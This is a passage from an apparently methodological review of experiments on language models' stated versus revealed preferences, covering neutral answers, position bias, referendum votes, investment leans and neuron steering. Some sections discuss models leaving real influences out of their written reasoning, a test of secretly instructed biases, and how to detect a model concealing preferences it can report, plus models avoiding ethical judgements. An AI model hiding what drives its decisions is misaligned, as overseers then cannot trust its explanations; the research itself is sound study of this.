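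A larger problem is that the general question and the concrete case don't always test the same thing. One general question is whether people put physical attractiveness ahead of financial success when they choose a partner. In the concrete case, the model plays Kate, who must choose between an average-looking man earning $90,000 and a very attractive man earning $70,000. A model can answer that most people put looks first and still choose the richer man as Kate without contradicting itself.

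GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but it would not steer a car into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, although someone who accepts one death to save five need not accept two.

### Allowing neutral answers

The answers a model is allowed to give can change the result completely. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 16 values drawn from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published, building on a method from Chiu and colleagues (2025). The general questions asked which of two conflicting values should take priority. The concrete cases were 3,000 dilemmas facing an AI system, such as one that monitors a clinical trial.

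Each possible action in a dilemma supported one or more values. When a model chose an action, the researchers counted a win for every value it supported and a loss for every value the other action supported. They converted these results into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players by whom they beat. This method has trouble separating values that usually appear together. If truthfulness and justice always support the same action, they have the same wins and losses, so the ratings can't show which one influences the model.

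Mahajan and colleagues compared three versions of the test. In some, the model could also answer that the values were equal or that the answer depended on the situation.

| General questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Markedly higher across models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

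When the prompt allowed neutral answers, they made up between 48.2% and 100% of a model's stated answers. The researchers excluded them and ranked the values using the remaining answers. For Llama 3.1 405B, this raised the ranking's correlation with the model's forced choices in the dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

The three-value example shows how dropping neutral answers can do this. Suppose the model is firm only that truthfulness matters more than privacy, and chose almost at random when forced to compare either value with protection. When allowed to be neutral, it answers "it depends" to both of those comparisons. The remaining comparison puts truthfulness above privacy, as the dilemmas do, so the disagreement disappears. If the discarded answers were noise, the new result is more accurate, but it covers only one of the three pairs of values.

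The same loss of coverage affects the real test. The 16 values form 240 ordered pairs, which the researchers presented in five wordings, for 1,200 answers. If 95% of these are neutral, only 60 remain, and each value appears in seven or eight of them on average. The remaining comparisons may also be the easy ones, such as truthfulness against creativity, on which a model's stated answers and choices were likely to agree anyway. A useful control would be to drop one model's forced answers wherever another model answered neutral. If the correlation rose just as much, the improvement would come from easier comparisons rather than from the first model's reports of its own uncertainty.

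The wording may also have contributed. Mahajan and colleagues wrote five new, more uniform versions of the general questions, and it is unclear whether the forced-choice baseline used these or the original wordings.

A model with strong preferences may still give a neutral answer. For example, it might consistently protect privacy in medical cases but override it in fraud investigations. "It depends" would then be an accurate answer to the general question, and excluding it would remove the most informative answer the model could give about its priorities.

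Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas lowered the correlation because some models hardly ever took a side. Gemma 3 4B called the options equal about 70% of the time, and some small Mistral models were neutral in nearly every dilemma. A ranking based on the few remaining choices is mostly noise, so its correlation with the stated ranking would be near zero even if the model had firm priorities. The low correlations therefore don't show that the models' choices contradict their stated values.

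Mahajan and colleagues also tried to raise the correlation between stated rankings and scenario choices by giving each model its own stated ranking and telling it to follow that order strictly. This rarely worked and often lowered the correlation, including for all the Claude models. If the models had merely failed to apply their general priorities, a reminder should have helped. The ranking may have been a poor summary of how they decide, or a list of 16 values may have been too long to apply.

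### What a ban on "hold" can invent

Forcing a model to choose produces an answer in every case, which makes models easy to compare, and it can reveal a lean that trained neutrality would hide. But it can make indifference look like a preference. In a balanced investment scenario, for example, "hold" is arguably the best answer, yet the models could not choose it.

Imagine two models that decide 100 balanced cases with "hold" allowed. One answers "buy" 80 times and "sell" 20 times. The other answers "buy" 8 times, "sell" twice and "hold" 90 times. Forbidding "hold" doesn't affect the first model, whose bias score is 0.6. The second model's score depends on what happens to its 90 "hold" answers:

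| How the "hold" answers change | Buy | Sell | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| They split evenly | 53 | 47 | 0.06 |
| They split like the model's other answers | 80 | 20 | 0.60 |
| They all become "buy" | 98 | 2 | 0.96 |

In the last case, the nearly indifferent model appears to have the stronger preference. This could happen simply because the prompt mentions "buy" first.

Running every case with and without the "hold" option would show the difference. The experimenter could report how often the model takes a side when it doesn't have to, and which side it takes. Adding counter-arguments would also help, since the first one should override a lean that only breaks ties.

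### A questionnaire and 48 referenda

Different tests can also disagree when both ask about policies. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) first gave 66 models 67 questions from a questionnaire that helps Swiss voters find candidates who share their views, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. He then had nine leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, vote on 48 national referenda from 2021 to 2026. In the main test, the models read only the government's short summary of each proposal, in German. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of these requests, which left eight models.

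On the questionnaire, the models generally agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing parties. Barmettler arranged six parties from left to right and correlated their positions with how often each model agreed with them. The average correlation was −0.77 on the questionnaire and 0.34 on the referenda, where none of the eight correlations was significant on its own. But all eight moved in the same direction, which would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.008).

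The models moved more towards the centre than to the right. They agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referenda. Claude was an exception, because the Green Liberals were its closest party in both tests.

An aversion to change could explain the shift in Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large, but not in the other six models. Left-wing parties recommend "yes" to new proposals disproportionately often, so a model that usually votes "no" will disagree with them even if it has no left-right preference. Grok 4.20 voted "yes" in only 3 of the 48 referenda and Mistral Large in 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. The other six voted "yes" between 45% and 65% of the time.

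Another possible explanation is that the models remembered the referendum results. GPT-5.4's votes matched the actual result in 47 of the 48 referenda. Barmettler argues that remembering results would not determine which party a model agrees with, but it could if the centrist parties were usually on the winning side. The models' match rate was not significantly lower for referenda held after their release, but Command A and Llama 4 Maverick had only eight such votes each, so this check could easily miss an effect.

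Exposure to balanced arguments is unlikely to explain the difference between the questionnaire answers and the referendum votes. The questionnaire prompts already included arguments for and against each proposal, while the main referendum prompts included none. When Barmettler added more background and then the full arguments from both sides, each model's vote stayed the same on 81% to 96% of the proposals. The answer formats also differed, with four levels of agreement in the questionnaire and two in the referenda. Barmettler found that merging the four levels into two would lower agreement overall but would not reverse its direction.

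The two tests covered different proposals, and the contrast between principle and practice is weaker than the title suggests. One questionnaire item, on whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, is as concrete as many referendum proposals. A researcher would have to present the same proposal in both forms to isolate the effect of a concrete decision.

Barmettler also reports that a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its direction on the referenda ($\rho$ = −0.25, p = 0.55). With eight models, a correlation had to be stronger than about ±0.74 to be significant, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

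Translations of the referendum texts help show how much of the mismatch could be noise. Mistral Large gave the same answer in all four national languages in only 50% of the referenda, so there is little reason to expect its votes to match its results on a different test. GPT-5.4 was consistent in 97.9% and Claude in 93.8%, so sensitivity to wording is a poor explanation for any shift in their results.

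### Energy shares in two experiments

Results for energy companies also seem to conflict. In the investment experiment, DeepSeek-V3 almost certainly leaned strongly towards buying energy shares, since its scores were high in every sector and it recommended buying nearly every company. But *The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.1 generally rated energy companies more negatively than those in any other sector.

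Twelve models read passages from 3,575 annual and quarterly reports by companies in the S&P 500. Each model scored the evidence from −1 (negative for the company) to 1 (positive) while playing a role such as short seller, risk manager or long-term investor. It could also recommend holding the shares. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave energy its lowest average score in every role except long-term investor. The lowest of all was −0.355, as a risk manager.

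These findings are compatible. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are different versions and may have different leanings. The experiments also measured different things. One measured how strongly the model leaned towards buying energy companies, and the other measured how energy ranked against other sectors. A model that recommended buying 80% of energy companies and 90% of companies in every other sector would show both results.

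The content of the reports differed too. A balanced scenario gives every company forecasts that cancel out, but real companies have unequal prospects. The reports date from 2013 to 2024, when the oil price collapsed twice, so many energy companies had bad news to disclose. An accurate reading of that news would also produce low scores for energy. The scores do seem to contain some information about the companies. Averaged over all models and roles, share returns over the year after a report were about 3 percentage points higher for the top-scoring fifth of reports than for the bottom fifth, though the models may have learned about some of those returns in training.

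The experiment provides clearer evidence that context can change an answer that is meant to be neutral. The prompt specified that the evidence score must not depend on the role or the user, but four of the roles with strong effects moved it by an average of 0.20. About 69% of this effect remained when every role received identical passages. Using the same outlook to describe the user instead of the model reduced the effect, by between 51% and 87% for the short seller's outlook.

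Scenario prompts often assign the model a role, such as investment analyst, while general questions usually don't. The role may therefore explain part of any gap between stated answers and scenario choices. An experimenter can check this by including the same role in both prompts or leaving it out of both.

### Short choices and long answers

Even two tests that use the same dilemmas can disagree if one requires a short answer and the other a long one. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) tested five families of small models on 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who takes your food without asking. In the short version, the model chose an action, and the researchers used these choices to infer its preferences among 301 values. In the long version, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected its most important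 values. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and a value counted as more important the earlier it first appeared.

The preferences from short and long answers correlated only weakly. Preferences from long answers of different lengths also correlated only weakly, although lists of 10 and 20 arguments agreed with each other better than either did with lists of 5.

Some of this disagreement comes from how the test works. A value that appears only in a model's sixth argument will be missing from a list of five. The model may also order its arguments by writing convention, such as putting the most obvious point first, despite the instruction to start with the most important values.

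Nair and Wang had each model answer repeatedly at the same length, which shows roughly how much its answers vary by chance. OLMo 7B's preferences in long answers varied a lot between repetitions, so their weak correlation with its short answers is not evidence that it has two conflicting sets of values. Models with more stable long answers provide better evidence that length matters. The models came from five families and had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and larger recent models may be more consistent.

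### Influences missing from the reasoning

The reasons a model gives for a choice can serve as another kind of stated answer, but they aren't always complete. In one of the dating scenarios from Gu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner when it played Peter and the higher earner when it played Kate. It justified Kate's choice by compatibility and financial stability and did not mention gender, although the characters' genders were the relevant difference between the prompts.

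Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for factors that influence models' decisions but that the models rarely mention in their reasoning. Seven models made decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions, and wrote out their reasoning. Another model proposed factors that might matter and, for each factor, produced two versions of each application meant to differ only in that factor. A factor counted as an unmentioned influence if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions and the deciding model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

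The effects were between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. All the gender effects that the models did not mention favoured women, and all the race effects they did not mention favoured minorities. Some models also favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. In two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and an acceptable risk in the other.

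Claude approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. Many of those changes probably had nothing to do with religion. The reported p-value implies that roughly 350 of the 2,500 pairs changed, about 220 in favour of minority religions and 130 against. If the 130 were random variation, about as many of the 220 probably were too, which leaves around 90 changes caused by religion. A model that reported every real influence would then cite religion in about 26% of the changed cases. Claude still fell well short of that, but by less than if religion had caused every change.

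To check whether the test can find hidden influences, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain factors, either secretly or openly. The method detected 85% of the secret biases and never misclassified an open one as unmentioned. Outside this check, they do not claim that the models omitted factors deliberately. A model's written reasoning is part of its output and may not include everything that affected its decision.

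Asking a model why it chose "buy" therefore can't replace changing the company's name and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Concealment, context or measurement error

Measurement error is the first explanation to check, because noise alone can make two identical sets of preferences look different. The size of the effect depends on each test's reliability, which is its correlation with a repetition of itself:

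$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{stated}}\,R_{\text{scenario}}}$$

If stated answers and scenario choices have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, even preferences that match perfectly will correlate at only about 0.65. Estimating reliability requires repeating the measurements with new wordings and new cases. Mahajan and colleagues describe their rankings as highly stable because they ran the models at temperature 0, but repeating an identical prompt at temperature 0 mostly repeats its errors. If the correlation stays low after correction for reliability, random error isn't the main cause.

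Systematic errors require changes to the test itself. The correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rises from 0.2 to 0.7 after a change to the stated questions, so at least one of those figures reflects the questions more than the model. The general question and the concrete case should concern the same choice, with the same role and the same permitted answers.

If a model's choices depend on context, researchers should be able to predict them. They could use half of the scenarios to find out which features, such as the role, the number of people at risk or whether a proposal alters the status quo, change the model's choices. If those features predict the choices in the other half, the model is responding consistently to circumstances that the general question left out. Grok's votes fit this description, since the rule "reject the proposal" predicts nearly all of them.

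Concealment is harder to establish because it requires that the model can report its preference but doesn't. One test is to describe a case and ask the model which option it would choose, then give the case to a fresh copy. If the predictions are wrong, the model can't report its preferences accurately, and there is no reason to assume it is hiding them. If they are right but the model still claims to be neutral when asked in general, it is withholding something it can report, though this may be because developers trained it not to express opinions. Evidence of deliberate concealment would be stronger if the model's answers became more accurate when the prompt indicated that nobody would hold them against it.

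None of these experiments included such a test. Their results support a mix of measurement error and context dependence, in proportions that vary between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have given neutral answers to 84% of general questions because it was trained to avoid taking sides, because it treats the answer as dependent on the case, or because it can't predict its own choices.

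## Whether the choices reveal a stable disposition

A model that answers "buy" in nearly every balanced scenario may have a preference that would also appear in other prompts and tasks. It may instead have a default that matters only when nothing else settles the choice. Or it may be responding to the format of the test, for example by picking whichever answer comes first. These explanations predict different results when an experimenter rewords the question, raises the cost of keeping to the usual choice, or changes the answer labels:

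| Explanation | New wording | A growing advantage for the other option | New answer labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preference that holds across contexts | Same choice | The model keeps its choice at first, then gives it up | Same option |
| A tie-breaking default | The choice may change, since little keeps it in place | The choice changes as soon as the advantage is noticeable | Same option, if the default concerns the options themselves |
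| A product of the format | The choice depends on the wording | The model may ignore the advantage | The choice follows the label or its position |

Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 usually kept their choice when the counter-arguments had a small majority. If they had only been breaking ties, they would have switched. But a model with a habit of answering "buy" would also have kept its choice. More than one explanation can apply to the same model, since a model that weighs the arguments properly might still use the position of the answers to break a tie.

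### Preference as a disposition

A dispositional account in philosophy identifies a belief or preference with what someone would do in a range of circumstances. Glass is fragile because it would break if something struck it, even if nothing ever does. People prefer tea to coffee if they would choose tea whenever they could have either. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models in *AI Revealed Preferences*, treating a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another. This lets them study preferences without deciding whether models are conscious or feel pleasure.

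On this account, even always answering "buy" to one particular prompt is a disposition, but it is so narrow that an investor can't infer from it how the model will answer other prompts. It is therefore more useful to ask how wide a range of circumstances a lean covers. Circumstances can also hide a disposition. A fragile glass doesn't break while it is wrapped in packing material, and a model trained to decline political questions may have a lean that its direct answers don't show.

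A list of past choices is weak evidence of a broad disposition. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, who argues that one can always fit a utility function (a value for each option) to a set of choices between pairs. They conclude that the test is whether the fitted values predict choices in new cases.

A more basic objection is that a model may have no single disposition to find. Ajayi and colleagues cite Shanahan and colleagues (2023) for the view that a language model resembles a superposition of many possible characters more than one stable identity. If a model answers "buy" 70% of the time, this could reflect one character with a mild lean, or a mixture in which 70% of the characters always buy and the rest always sell. Asking about several companies in the same conversation could help distinguish the two, since a mixture would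 produce some conversations full of "buy" answers and others full of "sell" answers. The test is imperfect because a model may also repeat an answer for consistency with its earlier ones.

Measuring preferences can still be useful despite this objection. Developers train models to present a fairly uniform character, and Ajayi and colleagues cite research that links personas to stable patterns inside models. The character that appears under ordinary prompts could have stable preferences even if an unusual prompt would bring out a different character. But an experimenter would have to specify which prompts a finding covers, and a bias score from a single prompt covers very few.

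### Consistent choices between equal options

Models can choose consistently even when neither option is better. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two numbers, baby names or fictional cities they preferred. They showed 200 pairs of each kind in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question. All five models chose the larger number 70% to 79% of the time. Four had a significant preference for names that start with a vowel. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first 82% of the time, while the other models were much less affected by order.

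Rewording the question strengthened some of these leans and weakened others. Occasionally there was a plausible reason. For example, asking which item a model would "select first" might favour names early in the alphabet. More often, Blumer and colleagues could find no explanation.

These results make it more plausible that some investment leans are tie-breaking defaults. A model that consistently picks certain numbers could also consistently pick certain companies, and this might never affect decisions where the evidence clearly favours one side. The effects of rewording are a good reason to use many versions of a prompt, since a lean that appears in only one version is of little use for predicting anything else.

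#### Choosing an option or a letter

Swapping the answer labels can show whether a model is choosing an option or a letter, but only if the experimenter analyzes the results for each labeling separately. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas and asked for a one-letter answer. Each option was labeled "A" in half of the 40 runs and "B" in the other half. On one dilemma, Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the labels changed, so it chose the same option 93% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 40 runs, so it chose each option exactly half the time and appeared to have no preference between them.

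Won and colleagues call this a position lock. Opus was locked on 11 of the 18 dilemmas and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all of them. A model that answered at random would seem locked on about a third of the dilemmas, so Claude Sonnet 5's count of nine is inconclusive.

The lock also depended on how the researchers accessed the models. They first used ordinary client software with little room for reasoning, and later connected to the models directly and enabled reasoning. The share of locked dilemmas fell from 61% to 22% for Opus and from 100% to 22% for DeepSeek. Decisiveness, measured as the absolute score from the investment experiment averaged over dilemmas, rose from 0.34 to 0.64 for Opus and from 0.06 to 0.63 for DeepSeek. Opus's whole increase in decisiveness came from the change of connection, before the researchers enabled reasoning.

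Won and colleagues do not claim that the later results are the models' true values, only that the earlier ones were invalid.

A model can pass this kind of check in one task and fail it in another. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered a small Qwen3 model $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set no deadline, swapping the positions of the options did not change the model's preference. When the prompt set a deadline one to five years away, only the six-month payment could arrive in time, yet the model chose the later one 47% to 53% of the time. Its choices depended strongly on the position of the options, so the near-even split did not reflect indecision. The style of the answer labels and the size of the reward had almost no effect. Several leading models, including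 GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the payment that could arrive in time at least 95% of the time.

### Choices with consequences

In the investment experiment, answering "buy" or "sell" has no consequences for the model. Wang and colleagues instead required models to carry out the task they chose. They tested 20 models from ten providers. In one test, a model chose between a short and a long version of the same task. In the others, it chose which of two questions to answer or which of two pieces of professional work to begin. The researchers cut off the professional work early to save money, but the models could not know this when they chose.

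The models generally chose the short version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and all 20 avoided giving ethical judgements and recommending products. The gap between a model's most and least preferred types of question was usually large enough for it to choose the preferred type 97% of the time. Several models also had a strong position bias, which the researchers estimated and removed.

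This is better evidence of stable preferences than a hypothetical choice, because the preferences persisted when the choice determined what the model did next. However, it is unclear whether a tedious task burdens a model as it does a person. The writing style could also explain part of the result. The most popular questions were synthetic ones designed to elicit what models write when they are free to choose a topic, whereas the main comparison questions came from Quora users. Models generally preferred well-written questions, so they may have liked the style of the synthetic ones as well as the subject.

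### Making one option better

If someone prefers one outcome to another, improving the preferred outcome shouldn't make them switch. Ajayi and colleagues took this principle from the philosopher Caspar Hare and tested it on 100 statements about topics such as personal finances, human well-being and US politics. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each statement, which gave a seven-step ladder including the original. The steps vary how good an outcome is, not the number of items in it. For example, the instructions show a poor-quality generator being replaced with an excellent one. The researchers kept only the ladders that passed several checks, one of which required GPT-5.5 to rank all seven steps correctly.

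They then had models choose between each step and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair, with each option first in half of the trials. If $p_t$ is the share of trials in which the model chose step $t$, a ladder passed against a given statement when

$$p_1 \leq p_2 \leq \cdots \leq p_7$$

The researchers also tested for a statistically significant upward trend, which can exist even if the share falls slightly at one step. These are the percentages for the six models that they tested both with and without reasoning:

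| Model | Passed, no reasoning | Passed, reasoning | Significant trend, no reasoning | Significant trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |

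When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 91% to 99% of the time. But they did not apply this ranking consistently when they compared the steps with other statements. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that current models have preferences, but these do not form a coherent set of values.

The pass rate is a doubtful measure of coherence, though, because a constant share also passes. A model that ignored every improvement would pass every time. So would a model that always answered "A", because it would choose each step in exactly half of the trials. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest pass rate and the lowest share of significant trends, and Ajayi and colleagues note that its choices hardly changed from step to step. Across all 16 model set-ups, the two measures correlate at about −0.54. A constant share can be reasonable if one outcome is much more important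 than the other, but it is no evidence that the model responds sensibly to improvements.

The pass rate can also be too strict. A version of GLM-4.5 without the usual assistant training passed only 10.1% of the time, although 87.4% of its trends were significant. The researchers scored this version from its word probabilities instead of its answers, so a dip too small to change any answer probably counted as a failure.

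Reasoning raised the pass rate for all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but lowered it for GLM-4.5. It also lowered the share of significant trends for all six models, so the GPT-5.4 pass rates may have risen partly because choices varied less between steps. Counting only ladders that both pass and have a significant trend would avoid rewarding models whose choices don't respond to the improvements.

Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were more coherent, whereas Ajayi and colleagues found that coherence did not reliably increase with size. The two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues counted cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. A model can rank a fixed set of options without any cycles and still react inconsistently when one of them improves.

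In the investment experiment's intensity test, flip rates rose as the intensity increased in steps, so the models' choices changed sensibly on average. Checking each company separately would show whether some choices changed in the wrong direction.

### Changing the number of options

A stable ranking should also stay the same when the number of options changes. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) presented 1,079 moral dilemmas to models that are now mostly obsolete. Each dilemma had six possible actions, one for each category in a psychological theory of moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. A model judged one action alone, or chose among two, three or all six.

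When all six actions were available, every model chose care and fairness most often and rarely chose sanctity or loyalty. This does not establish that the models shared the same values, because GPT-4o wrote the dilemmas and may have made some actions more appealing than others. The choices also varied with the format. GPT-4o seldom chose sanctity from several options but agreed with it fairly often when it was the only action presented. Llama 3 70B often chose authority from several options but rejected it when it was presented alone.

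Jotautaitė and colleagues interpret both patterns as inconsistency. GPT-4o's pattern may not be inconsistent, because an action can be acceptable without being the best one available. Llama's pattern is harder to reconcile with a stable preference, unless the model judged all six actions unacceptable and picked the least bad. Comparing only the choices among two, three and six actions would avoid this ambiguity, because a model with stable preferences that picks an action over five others should also pick it over each of them separately.

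### More time to reason

Extra reasoning might help a model apply its preferences more consistently. In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) tested this with ten older models on 20 subjects, including free speech, immigration and personal lifestyle. Each model answered every question five times in three ways: directly, after reasoning, and after reviewing its reasoning.

Reasoning made repeated answers slightly less consistent for nine of the ten models, lowering their reliability by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reviewing the reasoning did not raise any model's reliability above that of its direct answers, and Llama 3.2 3B's reliability fell from 0.92 to 0.82. Kour and colleagues suggest that different runs may follow different lines of reasoning and so reach different answers.

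They also measured whether a model took the same side on different questions about a subject. Answers ranged from −1 for one side to 1 for the other, and the consistency score was

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a model's average answers to the questions. Reasoning changed this score only a little for most models, and Kour and colleagues conclude that its benefits are limited.

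But the score depends on how strong the answers are. A model that always answers "neutral" gets a perfect score, while one that expresses strong opinions has more room to vary. Reasoning raised Llama 3.3 70B's consistency from 0.36 to 0.45, but the average strength of its answers fell from 0.79 to 0.69. Weakening every answer by that proportion would have raised the score to about 0.44 without changing which side the model took on any question. With reasoning, GPT-4o's consistency fell from 0.54 to 0.49 as the strength of its answers rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Strengthening every answer by that proportion would have lowered the score to about 0.35, so reasoning may have made GPT-4o's opinions more consistent relative to their strength. The effect of reasoning seems to vary between models, as it did in the ladder experiment.

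### Changing the lean with one neuron

Behavioural tests provide only indirect evidence of what produces a lean. In *Your AI, On a Dial*, Park and colleagues intervened inside the model to see whether the bias score would change. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, units whose numerical values change as the model processes text. Park and colleagues looked for a neuron they could adjust to control the model's overall tendency to buy or sell.

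They first estimated how much a small change in each neuron would affect the difference between the model's scores for "buy" and "sell":

$$G = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial d_s}{\partial a_{s,p}}\right|$$

Here $d_s$ is the "buy" score minus the "sell" score for company $s$, before the model converts the scores into word probabilities. The neuron's value at position $p$ in that company's prompt is $a_{s,p}$, and $n$ is the number of companies. Neurons with a high $G$ became candidates. The formula averages the effect over all companies before taking the absolute value, so if a neuron raised "buy" for technology companies and lowered it for energy companies, the effects would largely cancel. This step therefore favours neurons that shift $d_s$ in the same direction for all companies.

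The researchers then tested each candidate by adding a constant, $\Delta$, to its value at every position in the prompt and the reply. They split the companies into two groups. In the first group, they measured the bias score at different values of $\Delta$ and estimated which value would produce each target score. They applied those values to the second group and selected the neuron whose scores came closest to the targets. Qwen3-8B's best neuron had a typical error of 0.038 on the bias scale. The next four had errors between 0.048 and 0.108, so other neurons can also bring the bias score close to a target.

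In all five open-weight models, increasing $\Delta$ moved the bias score steadily in one direction. Four of the models ranged from selling nearly everything to buying nearly everything. DeepSeek-R1-14B had a narrower range, from about −0.82 to 0.62, because even at the extremes its reasoning could end in either answer.

Park and colleagues also used the neuron to bring each model's score as close to zero as possible:

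| Model | Original bias score | Score after adjustment | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.623 | −0.026 | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.575 | −0.010 | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.095 | 0.010 | 21.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.000 | No adjustment | 0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.029 | No adjustment | 0% |

Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-8B changed close to the minimum number of decisions that could produce their new scores, so nearly all the changes must have been from "buy" to "sell". DeepSeek-R1-14B changed 21% of its decisions when about 4% would have been enough to produce its new score, and most of the changes cancelled out. The adjustment seems to have disturbed this model's reasoning more than it shifted its preference between buying and selling.

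#### Responsiveness after the adjustment

A model could reach a score of zero by ignoring the arguments, so Park and colleagues varied the mix from four negative arguments to four positive ones. They fitted the results with

$$\pi(x) = \tanh(k(x - \delta))$$

where $x$ is the balance of positive and negative arguments. This is equivalent to the log-odds model of flip rates, because it implies

$$\log\frac{P(\text{buy})}{P(\text{sell})} = 2k(x - \delta)$$

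The lean is therefore $-2k\delta$, and the responsiveness is $2k$ per unit of $x$. The adjustment reduced the lean from 1.25 to −0.08 for Qwen3-8B and from 1.32 to −0.14 for Llama 4 Scout. Responsiveness changed by less than 10% in both models, so adjusting the neuron shifted the lean but left the models responsive to the arguments.

This test does not settle whether the models have confirmation bias. Every prompt had four arguments, so adding a supporting argument always meant removing a counter-argument, and the fit can't separate the weights of the two kinds.

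#### Rationales, searches and benchmarks

The adjustment also changed the reasons models gave. With two positive and two negative arguments about Boeing, Qwen3-8B originally chose "buy" and emphasised a defence contract and more efficient production. After the adjustment, it chose "sell" and emphasised weaker cash flow. As in the Diamondback example, the decision came before the reason, so the new reason may only be a justification for it. DeepSeek-R1-14B reasons before deciding, and in a case about ExxonMobil, its reasoning with and without the adjustment was identical for the first 831 characters. After that, it gave more weight to strong earnings in one version and to operational problems in the other.

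In another experiment, Qwen3-8B researched 417 companies by searching transcripts of their earnings calls. It wrote four search queries for each company, read short previews of ten passages, opened four of them, and wrote a recommendation and a memo. After an adjustment intended to make it neutral, its emphasis on bad news rose by 88% in the queries, 41% in the passages it opened and 74% in the memos. A model's lean can therefore affect which evidence it finds.

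The effect of adjusting the neuron also lasted as the researchers lengthened the prompt with unrelated transcripts, while an instruction to be pessimistic gradually lost its influence. This difference is not very surprising, because the instruction appears only once and the adjustment applies at every position.

Across seven general and financial benchmarks, the largest drop in performance was 1.6 percentage points, and no drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Qwen3-8B unexpectedly improved on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its score rose by 1.6 points when the adjustment left it leaning mildly towards buying, by 2.6 when it was neutral and by 4.0 when it leaned towards selling. Llama 4 Scout had smaller gains in the same order. The chosen neuron may therefore affect more than investment decisions in these two models.

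### Zero as a definition of neutrality

Park and colleagues define neutrality as an overall bias score of zero. This target is easy to measure, but they don't claim it is the right stance for every investor. If most shares rise over time, a well-informed model might reasonably buy more often than it sells, even when the arguments balance.

A score of zero can also have several causes. The models in this experiment always picked the most likely word, so they could not reach zero by choosing at random. Something in each case must have determined whether Gemma 4 answered "buy" or "sell". It may have been the company, the content or order of the arguments, or the order of the permitted answers. Park and colleagues reversed the order of the permitted answers in half of the trials, so a model that always picked the answer in the same position would score exactly zero. Gemma 4 clearly doesn't do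 this in general, because its choices follow the arguments when one side has more of them. But it might do this when the arguments are balanced, which is when the researchers measure neutrality.

A score of zero on one prompt does not necessarily carry over to another. Park and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the lean by changing only the prompt. The first described the model's measured lean and asked it to correct for it, or told it that tests had found no clear lean. The second gave the model the role of an impartial analyst, and the third removed the company's name and ticker.

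| Model | Original prompt | Told about its lean | Impartial role | Name removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.575 | 0.492 | 0.274 | 0.401 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.623 | −0.546 | −0.180 | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.095 | 0.673 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.000 | 0.856 | 0.341 | 0.291 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.029 | 1.000 | 0.497 | 0.650 |

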